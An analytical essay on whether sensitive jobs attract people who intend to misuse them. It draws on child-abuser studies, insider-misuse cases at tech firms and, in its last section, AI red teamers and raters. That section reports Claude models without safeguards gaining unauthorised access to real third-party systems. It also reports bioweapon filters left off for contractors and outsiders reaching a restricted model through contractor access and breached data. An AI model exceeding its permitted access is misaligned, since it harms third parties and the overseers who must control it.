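One of Sullivan's examples is a very clear case of deliberate entry. A teacher convicted of downloading child abuse images said he had thought of himself as a paedophile at 13. At 16 he decided to coach younger boys, and as he approached 18 he chose teaching as "the best opportunity to be around young boys".

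Most of the men had recognised their sexual interest in children by the time they started work. About 58% were aware of it by the age of 16 and 92.5% by 21, and 51.2% had already committed a contact offence against a child by 21. Only 57.5% said that access to children was any part of their reason for choosing the job, so at least 35% knew of their interest by 21 but did not give access as a reason. This is their own account, and some of them may have been deceiving Sullivan or themselves.

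These men were not typical of abusers, let alone of people with a sexual interest in children. They averaged 48 victims each, and some admitted to more than 100. More than half were Catholic clergy, whose profession required celibacy and gave them unusual authority over families.

The Australian criminologists Stephen Smallbone and Richard Wortley put much more weight on opportunity. In their research on convicted offenders in Queensland, many of the men were well into adulthood when they first abused a child, often one they already knew. On this view, circumstances such as having authority over a child and often being alone with them help to create the offence, and a man need not have spent years looking for a victim. But many of those men had abused children in their own families, and a man usually gets the opportunity to do that only when he becomes a father or moves in with a partner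 who has children. Late onset among fathers and stepfathers therefore doesn't tell us much about when a teacher or priest first thought of abusing a child.

There may be no sharp line between offenders who took the job in order to offend and those who didn't. Sullivan, Beech and colleagues compared men who had abused children at work with other abusers of similar age and IQ (*Comparing intra-familial and extra-familial child sexual abusers with professionals*). The professionals resembled other men who had abused children outside the family, for example in how often their victims included boys. Sullivan concludes that professional perpetrators are hard to tell apart from other offenders by their psychological profiles. That would make sense if men with much the same inclinations use whatever access they have, and only some of them choose a career to get it.

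### Why the shares differ

Sullivan's abusers appear much more likely than the American defence offenders to have taken the job at least partly in order to offend (57.5% against 11%), but much of this gap comes from which motives are counted. If only the men who said access was their sole reason count as deliberate entrants, Sullivan's figure falls to 15%, which is indistinguishable from 11% in samples this small. The rest of the 57.5% had mixed motives. Sullivan and Beech could identify these people because they asked them about their motives. Jaros and colleagues worked from press reports and court records, which would rarely show that a young army recruit had briefly wondered what secrets might be worth.

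There are also good reasons to expect a real difference. Sexual interest in children usually appears in adolescence, before people choose a career, so an 18-year-old who has it can choose teaching knowing that the job gives access to children. Debts, grievances and political disillusionment mostly come later, and a new army recruit probably doesn't know which documents he will handle or who would buy them.

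Offenders' own accounts could understate or overstate how much they planned. A man facing sentence has an obvious reason to say that he never planned the offence. A man who has been through treatment may have learned to take full responsibility, and may describe his early life as more calculated than it was. Sullivan notes that the vast majority of child sex offenders report, after treatment, that they knew of their interest before they were 18, which suggests that offenders' answers depend on when they are asked. Their excuses are even less informative about when the intention arose. One priest told Sullivan that the abuse was "almost an entitlement because I wasn't married, I worked awful hard". Jessica Harper also pointed to her long hours. Either could have come up with this justification before the first offence or years after it.

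A more basic problem is that all these studies cover only people who got caught. Paul Martin, who once ran the British agency that is now NPSA, told the CREST audience that the evidence on insiders is thin and biased towards underestimating the risk. The best insiders work covertly, he said, and some spies have operated inside high-security organisations for decades. Insiders helped by a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group will have been well trained to avoid detection.

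If people who took the job in order to offend are better at hiding, the studies undercount them. If they were half as likely to be convicted as people who turned later, the nine in the American defence study would represent 18 offenders. Compared with the same 74 others, that would make their true share about 20%. If they were a fifth as likely to be convicted, their share would be 38%. They would make up half of all offenders only if they were roughly an eighth as likely to be convicted.

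Detected cases could also overstate the share of offenders who took the job in order to offend. Someone who took a job for its access has a reason to misuse that access early and often, which gives an employer more chances to notice. A moderator who looks up one ex-girlfriend in his fourth year may never be noticed.

The share of misusers who took the job in order to offend should therefore vary considerably with what they want. It is probably small among moderators who sell account details or take bribes, as it seems to be among government and corporate insiders. It is likely to be higher among people who misuse a job reviewing CSAM, since their interest usually predates the job and the advert may describe the material. But it may still be lower than among the teachers and priests Sullivan studied. Those men wanted time alone with children who trusted them, which is hard to get without such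 a role. People who want abuse images have less need of a reviewing job, because the images circulate online and an employer may be watching the reviewer's screen. Hotline analysts who speak to victims have access closer to a teacher's.

### From a share of offenders to a selection ratio

Sensitive jobs could attract people who want to misuse them even if the 11% figure is right, because the share of offenders who took the job in order to offend also depends on how many other employees turn to misuse later. A job can strongly attract would-be misusers and still have so many opportunistic offenders that the deliberate ones are a small minority.

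This example uses the same invented company, which hires 10,000 people from a labour pool with 1 would-be misuser in every 1,000 and whose screening catches nobody. It assumes that everyone who took the job in order to offend goes on to do so. The table adds different rates, also invented, at which other employees start offending after they are hired.

| Selection ratio | Share of other staff who turn later | Deliberate entrants | Staff who turn later | Deliberate entrants' share of offenders |
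|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 30 | 299 | 9% |
| 1 | 3% | 10 | 300 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 5 | 2 | 71% |

With a selection ratio of 3, the job attracts people who intend to misuse it at three times the normal rate, yet in a badly run workplace they make up only 9% of offenders. With a ratio of 0.5, the job attracts them at half the normal rate, but they make up 71% of offenders because hardly anyone else offends.

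To work out the selection ratio, a researcher would need two more numbers. Let *M* be the share of all staff who misuse their access, *S* the share of those offenders who are deliberate entrants, and *b* the base rate of would-be misusers in the labour pool. Under the same assumptions,

selection ratio = (*M* × *S*) / *b*

If *S*, the share of offenders who took the job in order to offend, is 11%, as in the American defence cases, and *M*, the share of a company's moderators who misuse their access, is 1%, then about 1.1 in 1,000 moderators took the job in order to misuse it. The job attracts such people if that rate is higher than the share of the labour pool who would take the job for that purpose, and deters them if it is lower. Nobody has a good estimate of the share in the labour pool, and auditors are likely to miss some of the misuse that *M* should include.

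The same problem applies to the much higher share among men who abused children at work. Some of these men chose teaching or the priesthood for access to children, and some of those would otherwise have done something else. But a study of offenders can't include people with the same interest who stayed away because they feared being found out or didn't trust themselves. If enough people stayed away, the selection ratio for these professions could be below 1 even though more than half of the known offenders had access in mind when they joined.

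The ratio also matters less to an employer when most misuse starts after hiring. In the first row of the table, removing the attraction entirely would cut offenders from 329 to 310. In the third row, where few ordinary employees become offenders, it would cut them from 40 to 20.

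## Misuse found among platform moderators, support staff and engineers

A company that catches an employee reading a stranger's messages usually deals with it privately. So most of what outsiders know about misuse inside online companies comes from leaks, lawsuits and criminal cases.

The table lists eleven cases, or groups of cases, that became public. Several of them rest on allegations.

| Case | Role | Access used | Route into misuse | How it came to light | Outcome |
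|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2010 | Engineer | Accounts of four minors | In contact with at least one of them beforehand | Press report | Fired |
| Facebook, 2014–15 | 52 employees, many of them engineers | Profiles, messages, locations | Mostly men looking up women they were interested in | Company investigations, later a book | Fired |
| Twitter, 2014–15 | Media partnerships manager | Personal details of Saudi dissidents | Bribes from a Saudi official | FBI investigation | Convicted, sentenced to 42 months |
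| Twitter, 2014–15 | Second employee | Allegedly thousands of accounts | Allegedly recruited by Saudi officials | Twitter confronted him | Charged, left the country |
| Facebook, 2018 | Security-team member | User data | Reportedly stalked women | Press report | Fired |
| Google, 2018–20 | 80 employees | Mostly confidential company information | Unknown | Leaked document and its source | Fired |
| Wikimedia, 2021 | Volunteers on Chinese-language Wikipedia | Administrator powers | Suspected infiltration | Foundation's investigation | 7 banned, 12 lost administrator rights |
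| Meta, reported 2022 | More than two dozen employees and contractors, including security guards | Account-recovery tool | Some allegedly bribed by hackers | Internal investigation | Fired or disciplined |
| WhatsApp, date unclear | Outsourced moderator | Reported images | Alleged earlier arrest for possessing CSAM | Former colleague's claim | Unverified; no misuse alleged |
| Coinbase, 2024–25 | Outsourced support agents | Customer records | Bribed by hackers, some allegedly through colleagues | Coinbase's monitoring | Dismissals, one reported arrest |
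| Meta, London, 2025–26 | Engineer | About 30,000 private images, allegedly | Unknown | Meta found it | Fired, under police investigation |

No published evidence shows that any of the paid staff took the job for the access it gave them. The WhatsApp allegation comes closest to showing this for paid staff, and the Wikimedia case comes closest for volunteers. But, as in the American defence study, public sources rarely show why people applied.

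### Dismissals at Google and Facebook

Google dismissed 36 employees in 2020 for security-related reasons, according to an internal document reported in VICE's *Leaked Document Says Google Fired Dozens of Employees for Data Misuse*. The person who leaked the document gave the numbers for 2019 and 2018, which were 26 and 18. Google did not dispute any of these numbers in its reply to VICE.

Facebook fired 52 employees for exploiting their access to user data between January 2014 and August 2015, according to *An Ugly Truth*, a book by the New York Times reporters Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang. Pixel Envy's *In a Period of Eighteen Months, Over Fifty Facebook Engineers Were Fired* quotes the passage. Many other outlets have repeated the number, but they took it from the book, so they don't confirm it independently. Facebook didn't contest it. In a statement printed in Fox Business' *Facebook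 reportedly fired 52 employees who were caught spying on users*, a spokesperson said the company had fired every employee it found improperly accessing data.

Dividing these figures by the two companies' published headcounts gives rates. The Google rows use the year-end headcount of its parent company, Alphabet. Facebook grew from 6,337 employees at the start of 2014 to more than 11,000 by August 2015, so it averaged about 8,800 over the twenty months.

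| Company and period | Dismissals | Staff | Dismissals per 1,000 staff per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | 18 | 98,771 | 0.18 |
| Google, 2019 | 26 | 118,899 | 0.22 |
| Google, 2020 | 36 | 135,301 | 0.27 |
| Facebook, January 2014 to August 2015 | 52 | about 8,800 | 3.5 |

CPO Magazine's *Leaked Documents Indicate Google Fired Dozens for Data Misuse* gives a higher rate for Google, 0.04% of staff a year (0.4 per 1,000). The rate is based on a workforce of 100,000, but Google employed more people than that in 2020, the only year with enough dismissals to produce it.

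Google's dismissals doubled in two years, but its workforce also grew by more than a third, so dismissals per employee rose by a little under half. The numbers are small enough that chance alone could explain the rise.

The Google and Facebook figures measure different things. Of the security allegations against Google staff in 2020, 86% included mishandling of confidential information, such as passing internal documents to outsiders. Another 10% (13% in 2019) concerned misuse of systems, which covers looking at user or employee data against the rules, helping someone else do so, and altering or deleting the data. If the dismissals followed the same split, about four of the 36 people Google fired in 2020 would have misused its systems, or 0.03 per 1,000 staff. Facebook's rate would then be more than a hundred times higher.

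That estimate is rough, because an employer might fire someone for reading a user's email but only warn someone who forwarded a memo. Even so, the gap is too large to explain by who applied. Both companies hired engineers from much the same Californian labour market, and Facebook is unlikely to have attracted a hundred times as many people inclined to spy on users.

A better explanation is that Facebook gave far more people access to user data. At the time, everyone who worked there could see it regardless of job or seniority, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Facebook can never fix itself*. Google told VICE that it limited access to staff who needed it, required them to give a reason and monitored for anomalies. Part of the gap may also be due to differences in how hard each company looked for misuse and to the years between the two sets of figures.

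### Why these figures are minimums

The dismissals include only employees the companies caught. Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, reportedly warned that hundreds more might have gone unnoticed. If "hundreds" meant just 200, Facebook's true rate of misuse would have been about 17 per 1,000 staff a year instead of 3.5.

They also leave out people whom the company caught but didn't fire. Google, for example, can respond to mishandled data with a warning, training or coaching. They may also miss people who resign before the company can fire them. One of the two Twitter employees in the table allegedly resigned by email while fleeing the country.

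Both sets of figures refer to employees, so they probably omit contractors too. Boing Boing's *Facebook has repeatedly fired stalker employees, then covered it up* (2018), summarising an investigation by VICE's technology site Motherboard, reports that even contractors could access sensitive personal information about Facebook's users. A count of Facebook's own employees could also leave out its outsourced moderators.

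Dividing by the whole workforce lowers the rate further at a company that restricts access. If only a tenth of Google's staff could open user data, the misuse rate among them would be ten times the company-wide rate. This hardly matters at Facebook, because everyone there had access.

Some of the people Google fired may not have misused their positions in any ordinary sense. De Vynck, Bergen and Gallagher (2019) reported that in November 2019 Google fired four employees for what it called violations of its data-security policies, escalating a conflict between management and activist staff. It is unclear whether the 26 dismissals for 2019 include these four. If the total mixes disputes like this one with stalking, it would be a minimum for breaches of security rules but could overstate misuse that harms users.

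### Men who looked up women

Most of the engineers Facebook caught misusing user data were men looking up women they were interested in. They could see private messages, deleted photos and locations. Most only looked, but a few used what they found to meet or confront someone. One engineer quarrelled with a woman on holiday in Europe and used Facebook's data to track her to her new hotel. Another learned before a first date that the woman often went to Dolores Park in San Francisco, and found her there with her friends.

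These cases are poor evidence of self-selection. A man who looks up his date didn't join Facebook to spy on a woman he hadn't yet met. He might already have been prone to prying, but plenty of men like that work at companies where they have nothing to look up. The simplest explanation is that Facebook gave several thousand people, many of them young men, a very tempting tool and at first did little to stop them from misusing it.

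In an earlier and more troubling case, Google in 2010 fired David Barksdale, an engineer whose place in a technical group let him into the accounts of four minors, according to VICE's summary of a Gawker report. He read a 15-year-old boy's call logs, contact lists and chat transcripts, and when another teenager blocked him, he unblocked himself. He clearly misused his position to keep access to particular teenagers, but nothing in that account shows that he became an engineer for this purpose, and engineering would be a roundabout way to meet teenagers.

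Technical skill can also help a misuser avoid detection. A Meta engineer in London allegedly wrote a script to get round the company's detection systems and downloaded about 30,000 private images belonging to Facebook users, according to STV News' *Facebook worker faces criminal probe for ‘downloading 30,000 private pictures’*. Meta said it discovered the access, fired him, told the users and referred the matter to the police. Police arrested him in November 2025, Information Age reported, and he was on bail in April 2026 while the investigation continued. If the allegation is true, he planned the misuse, but he could have started planning it at any point in his employment.

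In 2018 Facebook fired a man accused of using his access to stalk women. He reportedly worked on its security team. Of the cases in the table, this is the closest to misuse by paid oversight staff, but too few details are public to show whether he wanted the access when he applied. Former employees also told Motherboard that Facebook had earlier fired people for stalking ex-partners, but they didn't link those cases to security work.

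### When outsiders buy the access

Twitter hired Ahmad Abouammo in 2013, and the bribes began at least eleven months later. He managed media partnerships for the Middle East and North Africa, a job that gave him a tool for retrieving users' private details, according to Collins (2026).

Prosecutors laid out the payments at his trial, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison* describes. In December 2014 a Saudi official met Abouammo in London and gave him a Hublot watch, which he later offered for sale on Craigslist, giving its value as $42,000. After that meeting he began repeatedly looking up several accounts, including that of an influential critic of the Saudi government. In February 2015 the official sent $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father. Another $100,000 arrived shortly after he left Twitter,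 with a note apologising for the delay. (Defender Services Office's *Trial for Falsifying Document Must Take Place Where Defendant Falsified Document* (2026) puts the total he received by wire at $300,000.)

A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, money laundering and other crimes. An appeals court upheld the conviction but ordered the trial judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that prosecutors had brought one charge, over a false invoice he gave the FBI, in the wrong part of the country. The ruling has no bearing on whether he sold user data.

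Prosecutors accuse a second Twitter employee, Ali Alzabarah, of passing data to the Saudis on a larger scale. He allegedly accessed thousands of accounts, according to Middle East Eye. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* (2019), Saudi officials and a go-between persuaded both men to misuse their logins between November 2014 and May 2015. When Twitter's managers confronted Alzabarah, he allegedly asked the go-between for help and left the United States the next day. He has not stood trial.

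On this account, the Saudi government persuaded two people at Twitter to use access they already had, so it did not need to plant anyone. Neither was a moderator. One was a partnerships manager, whose work with prominent users gave a foreign official an ordinary reason to meet him, and his access was enough.

Meta's account-recovery tool is an even clearer example of access that had little to do with why people took the job. The tool, known as "Oops" (short for Online Operations), let staff help friends, relatives and VIPs who had lost control of their accounts. Fox Business' *Meta fires several employees, security guards for 'hijacking user accounts'* reports that Meta also gave the tool to security guards from the contractor Allied Universal during onboarding. Some workers allegedly took thousands of dollars in bribes from hackers seeking access to accounts.

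The reports all draw on the Wall Street Journal but differ on the details. Dawn (2022) and TheWrap's *Meta Fired More Than 2 Dozen Workers for Taking Over Customer Accounts* report that Meta fired or disciplined more than two dozen people over the past year, while Fox Business reports that it fired two dozen over the past few years. Someone who applies to guard an office building is unlikely to know that the job gives access to strangers' Instagram accounts, so most of the guards must have been tempted only after they started.

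### The Coinbase bribes

The best-documented case of bribery among outsourced staff occurred at Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange. Hackers paid overseas customer support agents for customer records. The hackers, or others working with them, then posed as Coinbase staff and persuaded customers to hand over their cryptocurrency. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) reports that the breach affected more than 69,000 customers and that Coinbase expected it to cost between $180 million and $400 million.

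Some of the agents worked in Indore, India, for TaskUs, an American outsourcing firm that also sells content moderation. A source told Weiss and Roberts that TaskUs paid its workers in India $500 to $700 a month. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a lawsuit over the theft. According to the lawsuit, the hackers paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account. That is about nine to twelve days' wages. The plaintiffs allege that one employee sometimes took 200 photographs in a day. If the hackers paid for all of them, she made $40,000 on such a day, roughly five to seven years' pay.

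The plaintiffs also allege that she and an accomplice recruited other TaskUs employees between September 2024 and January 2025, and that team leaders and operations managers took part. TaskUs denies this and says it found only two employees who stole customer data. It has also alleged, without giving details, that Coinbase's own employees were involved.

The two sides disagree about the scale of the misuse partly because TaskUs let 226 people go from the Indore site in January 2025. The plaintiffs say it did so because the conspiracy had spread so far that the company couldn't identify everyone involved. If TaskUs is right that there were only two thieves, at least 224 of those people had stolen nothing, and the rate at the site was about 9 per 1,000. If the plaintiffs are right, the rate was higher. Neither rate would represent support agents in general, because Indore made the news only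 for its scandal, and many sites where nobody took a bribe were never reported on.

Recruitment by colleagues also makes the number of offenders misleading. Suppose hackers recruit one agent, who then persuades nine others. A researcher who treated these as ten separate decisions would conclude that the problem was far more widespread in that job than it was. The researcher would also overestimate how much the job attracts people who want to misuse it, since the nine might never have stolen anything if they had worked with different colleagues.

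The investigator Sergio Garcia told Weiss and Roberts that low pay makes support agents more susceptible to bribes. But Abouammo had a professional job in San Francisco and also took bribes, though the Saudis paid him much more. Raising wages should make bribery too expensive for some hackers, but probably not for a government.

Bribes affect who applies only if applicants expect them, which could start to happen once bribes become common knowledge. An applicant in Indore in 2023 probably didn't know that hackers would pay $200 for a photograph, but one who followed the news in 2026 might. A criminal group could also send its own people to apply, especially to a firm that hires in large numbers, but the public allegations in the Coinbase case describe only the recruitment of existing staff.

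Coinbase found the theft partly through its own monitoring. Its *Notice of Data Breach* says the company detected a small number of people at its overseas support sites improperly accessing customer information. In December 2025 its chief executive announced that a former support agent had been arrested in India, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

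### A WhatsApp moderator with an alleged prior arrest

One man made the allegation that bears most directly on whether moderation attracts people who want illegal images. He worked for Accenture, which Meta paid to moderate WhatsApp, and decided whether images showed child sexual abuse. In VICE's *The Worst Things I’ve Seen as a WhatsApp Moderator*, he alleges that a colleague who regularly chose to assess the worst content had previously been arrested for possessing child abuse material.

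Accenture did not address the allegation in its statement to VICE, but described in general terms its commitment to keeping platforms safe. No second source has confirmed the allegation. VICE did not explain in its written summary how the moderator knew about the arrest, and an arrest is not a conviction. The summary also contains no claim that the colleague copied images or did anything else the job didn't allow.

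If the arrest did happen, it would suggest that someone with a possible sexual interest in children got a job reviewing CSAM and then chose to see more of it. That would be a serious failure by the employer. But it wouldn't show that the job attracts such people at an unusual rate, because an employer that hires thousands of people without checks can expect to hire a few of them by chance.

The colleague's eagerness is weaker evidence than it seems. Ralph Spencer, who handled illegal images at the internet company AOL, spent far longer with the worst material than most moderators ever do. In Community Signal's *Building a Database of CSAM for AOL, One Image at a Time*, he describes selecting the images for AOL's detection system himself. With the legal department's permission, he went through the emails of accounts that AOL had closed for sending child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and saved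 what he found. One of his AOL colleagues turned the images into hashes, digital fingerprints that let software recognise an exact copy. The database grew from a few thousand images in 2008 to more than 98,000 hashes by the time Spencer left in 2015.

Spencer didn't seek out this work. After an earlier online service laid him off, he took a city government job at half the pay, got fed up and sent out three applications. Only AOL replied. He started by answering complaints about chat rooms and email, and later became the third permanent member of the team that dealt with pornographic images. His colleagues gradually left, some because they were tired of the material, until he was the only one doing it.

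Spencer said he stayed partly because of a girl in his apartment building who had been sexually abused. He felt he hadn't done enough for her and hoped to help some of the children in the pictures. We have only his word for this motive, as we would with a misuser, but his work also contributed to numerous arrests and convictions. He sought out CSAM, saved it and stayed for years after everyone else had quit, so a manager who looked only for those behaviors would have picked him out first.

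### The missing court cases

The table includes no convictions of moderators, hotline analysts or police image examiners for CSAM offences. This is not evidence that such convictions are rare, because the table draws on news reports, company statements and a few prosecutions rather than a systematic search of court records. Such convictions would also be hard to find, because courts record the defendant's name and the charge, and a news story might describe a moderator at an outsourcing firm only as a call-centre worker.

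Spencer recalls that in 2011 AOL's system helped catch a senior law enforcement official, the head of the Miami office of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), who had been sending CSAM through his own AOL account. AOL had previously asked ICE for help with a large collection of CSAM on a German account. Spencer inferred that the official's position must have given him access to a huge number of images, but offered no evidence that he took any from work. By Spencer's account, the official had a sexual interest in such material and held a job close to it, but it is unclear whether he ever misused the job.

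### Suspected infiltration of Chinese-language Wikipedia

The concern that people seek these roles in order to misuse them is more explicit in the Wikimedia case. In September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, banned seven users connected with its Chinese-language edition and removed administrator rights from twelve others. Administrators are volunteers, chosen by and from the editors, who can delete pages and block other users.

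Maggie Dennis, who announced the decision for the Foundation, said it had been investigating infiltration of Wikimedia's systems, including positions with access to personal information. She described people who had won their communities' trust in order to get access and pursue an agenda at odds with the project's aims, and trusted volunteers whom outside groups had pressured. The Foundation thus suspected both people who sought access in order to misuse it and people who began misusing their positions later, but it didn't publish evidence showing which of the nineteen belonged to each group.

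Other editors faced a serious risk, because someone who learned the identity of a volunteer writing about Hong Kong or Chinese politics could reveal it to the police. But the dispute was also about who controlled the encyclopedia, and members of the mainland Chinese editors' group at the centre of it rejected the Foundation's account. The Foundation had a great deal of inside information and thought people were seeking volunteer roles for bad reasons, but the case can't be used to estimate how many were.

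Volunteer roles like these may be easier to infiltrate than paid ones. A candidate can build a reputation over months under a pseudonym while keeping another job. An organised group can also vote for its own members, which it can't do at a moderation firm. Even if every suspicion about the Chinese-language administrators were correct, that would be weak evidence about people who apply for paid moderation jobs.

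### Whether oversight staff appear more often

Of the eleven entries in the table, three concern people whose main role was to protect users or enforce rules: Facebook's security-team member, the WhatsApp moderator and the Wikimedia volunteers. In the WhatsApp case nobody has publicly alleged misuse. That leaves one paid oversight worker who reportedly misused his access, against dozens of engineers, support agents and other staff. (Meta's security guards protected its buildings, and their access to accounts was incidental.)

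This evidence doesn't show that oversight staff are more trustworthy. The largest totals, from Google and Facebook, don't break down dismissals by role, so they could include any number of trust and safety employees. Both totals would also leave out outsourced moderators. If an outsourcing firm fires a moderator for looking up an ex-girlfriend, the companies involved have little reason to disclose it.

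The chance of being caught also differs between jobs. If close surveillance makes outsourced moderators easier to catch than engineers, their absence from the record is slight evidence that they misuse their access less. How strong that evidence is can't be determined, because companies publicise so few of the cases they find.

Everyone at Facebook could access user data in 2014 and 2015, so the company could have compared the dismissal rate among its trust and safety employees with the rate among engineers with the same access.

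Even with that breakdown, 52 dismissals would have been too few for a reliable comparison. If 5% of Facebook's employees worked in trust and safety and misused their access at the same rate as everyone else, they would account for two or three of the dismissals. At double the rate, they would account for about five. But even with equal rates, five or more would occur by chance about one time in eight.

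A researcher would need about 220 dismissals to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate. Facebook's 52, Google's 80 and Meta's two dozen total only about 156, and most of Google's were for mishandling company information.

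## Red teamers, evaluators and raters at AI companies

Employers want red teamers who are good at breaking an AI model's safeguards. Someone who wanted to misuse a model would need the same skill.

### How AI companies find testers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, finds testers and raters through most of the common routes. Its *Voluntary Commitments* describes an in-house Frontier Red Team, consultations with outside experts, and evaluations by METR and by the British and American government institutes. *Anthropic*, an outside summary of the company's system card for its Mythos Preview model, also mentions crowd workers from data-work platforms, who choose between answers and try to provoke bad ones. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities and safety tests.) Anthropic also pays bounties to outsiders who find ways round its safeguards.

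These routes differ in how well an applicant can foresee the access, and so in how far the access could attract anyone.

| Route | What gets someone in | Usual access | Can an applicant foresee it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff red team | Research or security record, interviews | Unreleased models, often without safeguards | Yes |
| Invited expert | Reputation in a field such as virology | A model with filters relaxed for the study | Mostly |
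| Outside evaluation group | The group's record, then its own hiring | Unreleased models, some without safeguards | Yes |
| Competition or bounty | Finding a way past the safeguards | Usually a model with its safeguards on | Yes, from the published rules |
| Rating platform | Sign-up, a skills test, the vendor's checks | Whatever the task contains | Often not |

Competitions reward jailbreaking (getting past a model's safeguards) most directly. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a new set of filters, and it paid $55,000 to the four of 339 participants who got through every level. Outsiders seem to find things that staff miss. The AI commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's goal for its own red team to one day find more jailbreaks than all its bounty hunters combined.

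Hiring for skill at jailbreaking can concentrate would-be misusers even if the job doesn't especially attract them. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a red-teaming job and two of them want to misuse it. Both are good at breaking safeguards, and so are 300 of the other 998. If the employer hires only the skilled applicants, the misusers' share rises from 0.2% of applicants to about 0.7% of recruits, because the employer turns away most of the honest applicants. But 300 of the 302 recruits are honest, so skill at jailbreaking is close to useless as a warning sign.

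The same goes for eagerness to use unreleased models. Many people go into AI testing to see new systems before anyone else does, and a tester bored by new models would probably do the job poorly.

### What the access is worth

A tester's access gives someone writing scam emails almost nothing beyond what public or downloadable models already offer, but it could give someone planning a serious cyberattack a great deal more.

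Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because it could be used to attack other people's software. In testing, the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for some of them, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026). An attacker with the same list could have tried to exploit them instead.

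The advantage doesn't last long. Anthropic's next restricted model, Mythos 5, has a public version called Fable 5. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the two have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but Fable 5 has broader blocking filters. The public can therefore use much the same model as trusted organisations, except for requests the filters block.

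Privileged access to a model like that is valuable mostly because the filters are off. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for the two models describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". If they are that hard to break from outside, a misuser gains more from a job that gives access without them. Downloadable models with their safeguards removed limit this gain. If they trail the best restricted models by six months, say, a tester's access gives a six-month lead, which matters more for finding new software vulnerabilities than for most other purposes.

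Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls it standard to turn the filters off for cybersecurity evaluations. It describes four incidents in which Claude models, running without their cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to third parties' real systems. An outside evaluation partner had built the tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In a separate UK AI Security Institute test, summarised in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it also took unauthorised actions.

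Nobody has suggested these evaluators meant harm. But if a model can break into a stranger's system because of a configuration error, a malicious evaluator could presumably cause the same thing on purpose. Anthropic also took until August to find one of the four incidents, which had happened in January 2026 and which its first search had missed.

Testing models in biology requires people to ask dangerous questions. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview lists expert red teaming and two "uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people with a task. One trial used a virology protocol and the other a catastrophic biological scenario. A model that refused to answer would be of little use in either trial, so Anthropic has to rely partly on the participants' good character to prevent the misuse that filters are meant to prevent among the public.

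### Fifty thousand contractors without biology filters

The closest thing to a large audit of AI raters happened by accident. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the company's account of the failure. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. The setting that turned off the filters also disabled the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review.

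Outside vendors had vetted the red teamers, and many vendors could not have screened out even someone trying to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of these vendors.

The company then had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

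This is only partly reassuring, because the review may have missed some misusers. If it would have caught every bioweapons misuser and found none among 50,000 people, the true rate is probably below 6 per 100,000 (the upper end of a 95% interval). If it would have caught only one in ten, that limit rises to 60 per 100,000.

The review was least able to detect misuse by red teamers who are paid to ask for dangerous biology, because a sincere request looks exactly like their normal work. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 flagged ones, there would have been about a 5% chance of picking no concerning transcripts even if as many as 34 of the 378 were concerning. A human reader also might not have recognised a sincere request.

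The episode provides very little evidence about whether these jobs attract people who want to misuse them, because raters had no obvious way of knowing when they signed up that the filters would be off. It is better evidence of what happens when a company gives dangerous access to many people who took the job for the wages. Apparently almost none of them tried to use it for weapons, as one would expect given how few people want a biological weapon.

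### The Mythos Preview case

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to selected organisations so that they could fix their own software first. The programme included twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic, and around 40 other organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

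Nearly all the detail comes from one anonymous member of the group. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reprints much of what this person told Bloomberg. The group met in a private Discord channel and looked for information about unreleased AI models as a hobby. The source had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models for another company and had permission to use some of them. The group used that access and guessed where Anthropic kept the new model, with help from information from a data breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers.

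The source said the group wanted to play with new models and did not want to cause harm. According to the source, the group had used Mythos only for tasks like building simple websites, and not for cybersecurity. The source also said the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

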